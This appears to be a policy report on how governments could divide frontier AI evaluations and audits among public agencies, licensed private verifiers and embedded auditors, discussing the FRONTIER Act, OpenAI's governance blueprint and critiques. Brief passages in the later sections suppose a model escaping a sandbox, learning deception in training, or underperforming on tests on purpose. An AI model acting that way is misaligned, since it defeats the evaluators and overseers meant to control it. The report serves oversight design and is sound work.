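In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, an attack on a plant could be catastrophic and the information is restricted, so public officials judge the evidence themselves and collect it jointly with the plants' staff. Radio devices are at the other extreme. There are too many for officials to examine each one, and a faulty one does comparatively little harm, so private auditors test the devices and judge the results, and public bodies check only the auditors.

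From these cases the researchers derived three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. An auditor chosen by the company is acceptable only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Private auditors suit work that comes in large volumes and reveals little sensitive information.
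3. Choose the kind of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

By this logic, public bodies would take a direct part in testing AI for critical risks when the tests need grey-box or white-box access and sensitive information. Private auditors under public supervision would run standard benchmarks and check companies' governance and security. This division could change over time. In aviation and medicine, public bodies learned from long access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidelines and gradually let private auditors do more.

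The nine cases show how governments have divided the work, but not whether they divided it well. Stein and his co-authors assume that an arrangement works well when the auditor's strengths fit the task, but they did not measure results. Even heavy public involvement in aircraft certification did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX failures.

### Who should write the test?

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, covers the development of evaluations, which comes before running them. Someone has to choose the threat, write the tasks, find ways to draw out the model's best performance and set the scoring rules. A government institute could do this alone or with contracted experts, give grants to third parties, or leave the job to AI companies.

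The memo's summary mentions nine criteria for choosing among the three approaches, though its text describes eight. Four depend on the risk: the expertise it requires, the need for secret information, the urgency of the evaluation, and how much it matters that the test's developer truly wants to prevent the harm. The other four depend on the method: the model access it requires, the technical skill it requires, its cost, and how easily someone else could verify that the test works.

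The government applies these criteria in two steps. It first rules out anyone who lacks the necessary skills, clearance, access or money. It then asks which of the remaining candidates would be fastest and which are independent enough, given how important the risk is. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, the government also asks whether a public body could detect a faulty test and how long that would take.

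One of the memo's examples is a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons. Writing this test could require classified information and nearly white-box access, so the memo recommends giving the work to a public institute. Another example is a test of how much a model helps would-be bioweapon makers with information that is already public, which researchers could measure by comparing people who work with and without the model. For this test, the memo recommends public grants to several third parties, and possibly a legal duty on companies to develop some tests that others can verify. It recommends the same for black-box tests of hacking.

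### Where the methods disagree

Both methods give the government the work that combines severe risks, secret information and deep access. Merlin Stein, Robert Trager and Amin Oueslati helped write both papers, so this agreement is weaker support than it would be if the papers had no authors in common.

The two proposals treat an AI company's own work differently. Under the three-step logic, a company may not select its own auditor when a risk is severe and poorly understood. Thurnherr and colleagues would let the company itself write a test for such a risk, provided that others can check it. The proposals differ partly because they address different stages of the work, since Stein and his co-authors also expect companies to help design audits. A sensible compromise is to let a company write a test but have someone else run it and judge the result.

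The two approaches could also give different answers in urgent cases. If a new danger appeared and no good test existed, Thurnherr and her co-authors would turn to whoever could write one fastest, which might be a private evaluator. Speed is not a separate factor in the three-step logic, but the number of companies is. If the number of frontier developers rose from six to sixty, the three-step logic would move more work to private auditors, while the sorting process would give much the same answers.

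Neither method reveals much about the risks of a company's own AI agents. In 2024, Stein and colleagues proposed that private firms do governance and security audits because other industries had mature ways of doing them. But checking whether a company would notice a misbehaving agent still has no agreed standards, and the work exposes valuable secrets. This audit is now critical by the paper's criteria, so it should be done by a public inspector or by a private auditor that a public body appoints.

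### Licensed verifiers with public enforcers behind them

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan developed with Jay Obernolte, would rely on private bodies licensed by the government. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the licensing. Applicants would submit their benchmarks, methods, staff qualifications and subcontractors for approval, and would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry.

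These verifiers would assess only the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Companies above a lower threshold would undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. State attorneys general could sign up to receive reports and referrals, so state as well as federal enforcers could act on the verifiers' findings.

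The bill's licensing provisions do not specify where verifiers must work. But Commerce would set minimum requirements for assessments and could use them to require a permanent team inside each company, which would make the verifiers embedded auditors with a public licence.

The bill defines an acceptable level of risk as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A verifier would therefore have to weigh, say, faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic. Stein and colleagues would leave that kind of judgement to a public body. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps early, instead of only when a catastrophe is imminent. Trahan's November changes would partly allow this by letting officials order repairs.

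The original June draft would also have set up a testbed programme in which public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

### Research centres that test, agencies that decide

Mingyan Liu's plan for Executive Order 14409 keeps the whole process within the government's security system. The full text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), sets out five steps:

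1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a federally funded research centre, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory.
3. The centre tests the model in a sealed environment and keeps full logs.
4. It reports whether the model exceeds each threshold, falls short of it or remains undetermined, and explains the limits of the tests.
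5. The director of the NSA makes the final decision.

Liu estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations a year would take the equivalent of 38 to 58 full-time staff and cost roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million in later years. Liu thinks CAISI's budget is too small to test that many models within the order's 30 days.

The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so AI companies could not influence them through fees. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay them, so they would be more independent of developers than of the official whose decisions they inform. The centres also would not write the benchmarks, and the agencies could ignore a centre's warning that a benchmark measured the wrong skills. Review by someone outside the department, such as a congressional office with cleared staff, would help with both problems.

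### OpenAI's blueprint and a critic's reply

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives CAISI the central role. Once CAISI had enough staff and money, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend improvements but could not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Private auditors would check compliance every year. Organisations certified by CAISI would also periodically examine work inside the companies, including internal deployment, monitoring and the use of AI to speed up AI development.

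The division is close to what the two allocation methods suggest, but a lot depends on the deadline. If CAISI did not finish in time, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. In an Institute for Security and Technology critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Instead of automatic permission, she suggests a limited extension, which would give the testers a chance to finish and still protect companies from endless delay.

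Khan also questions the need for a new profession of private assessors. The federal scheme for approving cloud services uses them because there are too many services for officials to examine. Since there are only about five frontier developers, she argues, government assessors might be quicker to set up and harder for industry to influence. Liu cites the same scheme as a model, but because it separates the assessor from the official who decides on approval. A government could keep that separation without letting companies pay their assessors.

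OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. If the state laws lapsed before CAISI had working tests and certified assessors, there could be years with neither system in operation. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until both were ready.

Khan's objection to the lack of power to block releases is harder to settle. Publishing a warning may shame a company into waiting, and the threat of lawsuits may make it careful, but neither can undo a catastrophe. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stronger system in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed their tests. An official's mistake would also do more damage under that system, so it would need a quick appeals process.

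### One model, six checks

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in eight weeks. Early tests suggest that it knows a lot of virology and is good at finding flaws in software. Hundreds of copies already work as agents on the company's own code. A lead agency, probably CAISI, could divide the checks like this:

| Check | Who does it | Access | Skills | Who else needs the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
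| Bioweapons help that only secret knowledge can reveal | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | Helpful-only version on classified computers, with further training | Cleared biologists, machine-learning researchers | The developer, without the secret details |
| Help that novices could get from public knowledge | Third-party evaluator with a public grant | Helpful-only version through an API | Biologists, designers of human trials | CAISI's biology team |
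| Hacking ability | Federal research centre, plus a private evaluator using its own tests | Helpful-only version with software tools | Offensive hackers | The embedded auditors; CISA |
| Control of internal agents | Embedded auditors appointed by the lead agency | Live monitors, permissions, logs and staff | Security engineers | The hacking testers |
| Deception or cheating learned in training | The same embedded auditors | Checkpoints, training records and white-box tools | Alignment researchers | Everyone testing the model |
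| Compliance with the company's safety framework | Accredited private auditor | Documents and interviews | Compliance auditors | The embedded auditors |

All six results would also go to the lead agency. The embedded auditors should begin at once, because the agents are already at work. The study of novices may take longer than eight weeks, so the evaluator would have to start with an earlier checkpoint and repeat part of the study on the final one.

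Using several bodies also spreads the work. Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 that for each critical model, expert red-teaming, deeper tests for behaviour such as deception, and studies of people using the model might each take 10 to 100 full-time staff for a month. Even the lowest estimates total 30 people, about as many as CAISI seems to have. AI agents can now do some of this work, but CAISI would struggle to evaluate two such models at once without outside help.

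### What the teams have to tell each other

Some dangers appear only when someone combines two results. The hacking testers might find that the model can escape from a common type of sandbox, while the embedded auditors find that the company uses that type and leaves some agents connected to the internet. Neither fact is an emergency alone, but together they mean that the company should disconnect those agents the same day.

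One team's finding can also change how other teams read their results. If the embedded auditors discover that the model learned to underperform on certain tests, a low biology score is no longer reassuring, and the biologists need to know that before they write their report.

The government can't share secret information as freely as outside evaluators can share their findings. If the novices in the public study keep failing at one stage of an experiment, the evaluator can tell CAISI's team, which can check whether the model could get them past it. In return, the government may be able to send only a general warning if its own findings are secret. Khan expects the necessary clearances and channels between agencies to be a serious obstacle, possibly a bigger one than gathering the secret information.

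The teams must also be sure they are discussing the same model. The developer could give each checkpoint a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from its weights, and every report could include the fingerprint of the checkpoint tested. A result from an older checkpoint would then be easy to spot.

### Duplicated requests

Several teams will ask the company for the same models, documents and interviews. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard often recommends a minimum of 20 working days. If four teams each needed that long and worked one after another, the company would wait 16 weeks. Working at the same time would cut the wait to four weeks, but the same few engineers would have to answer every team's questions.

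The lead agency could combine the requests into one list, and the company could prepare a single set of models and documents. A testbed could host them for teams that don't need to be on site. Common standards would also save work, though Khan warns that they give the industry a single set of rules to influence. The savings should come from paperwork and set-up rather than from dropping independent second tests.

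### Gaps in responsibility

With six checks under way, each team may assume that another has covered a danger. In the sixth week, for example, the company might connect the model to software that controls laboratory robots. The biologists tested the model without the robots, the embedded auditors are looking at coding agents, and the compliance auditor finds that the company followed its own procedure for updates. Their reports could all be accurate and still leave out the connection to the robots, which is the most dangerous change.

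The lead agency could keep a list of risks, assign each to one named owner, and take charge of any left unassigned. Until the model is released, the company would have to report important changes, and the agency would decide which tests to repeat.

Shared work also makes it harder to say who is to blame. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. It may also tempt them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, so they should have to rank their findings by seriousness.

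### A larger circle with access to secrets

Every additional team with access to a model is another possible source of leaks. Liu makes this point about partners who get early access, and it applies to testers too. Under the FRONTIER Act, dozens of state attorneys general could also ask for reports.

Most of these people don't need the same secrets. The biologists don't need the company's source code, for example, and the compliance auditor doesn't need the questions about viruses. Each team could keep its evidence and pass on only its conclusions, with enough detail for others to act. But someone has to see enough of all the evidence to notice dangerous combinations, and that should be a small group at the lead agency. The group should have its own secure systems, because its files would be more valuable to spies than any single team's.

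The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October suggests that company staff also need clear rules. When several outside teams are in contact with a company, an engineer could easily give one team information meant for another. A written list of what each team may receive would protect both the company's secrets and the engineers who answer auditors' questions.
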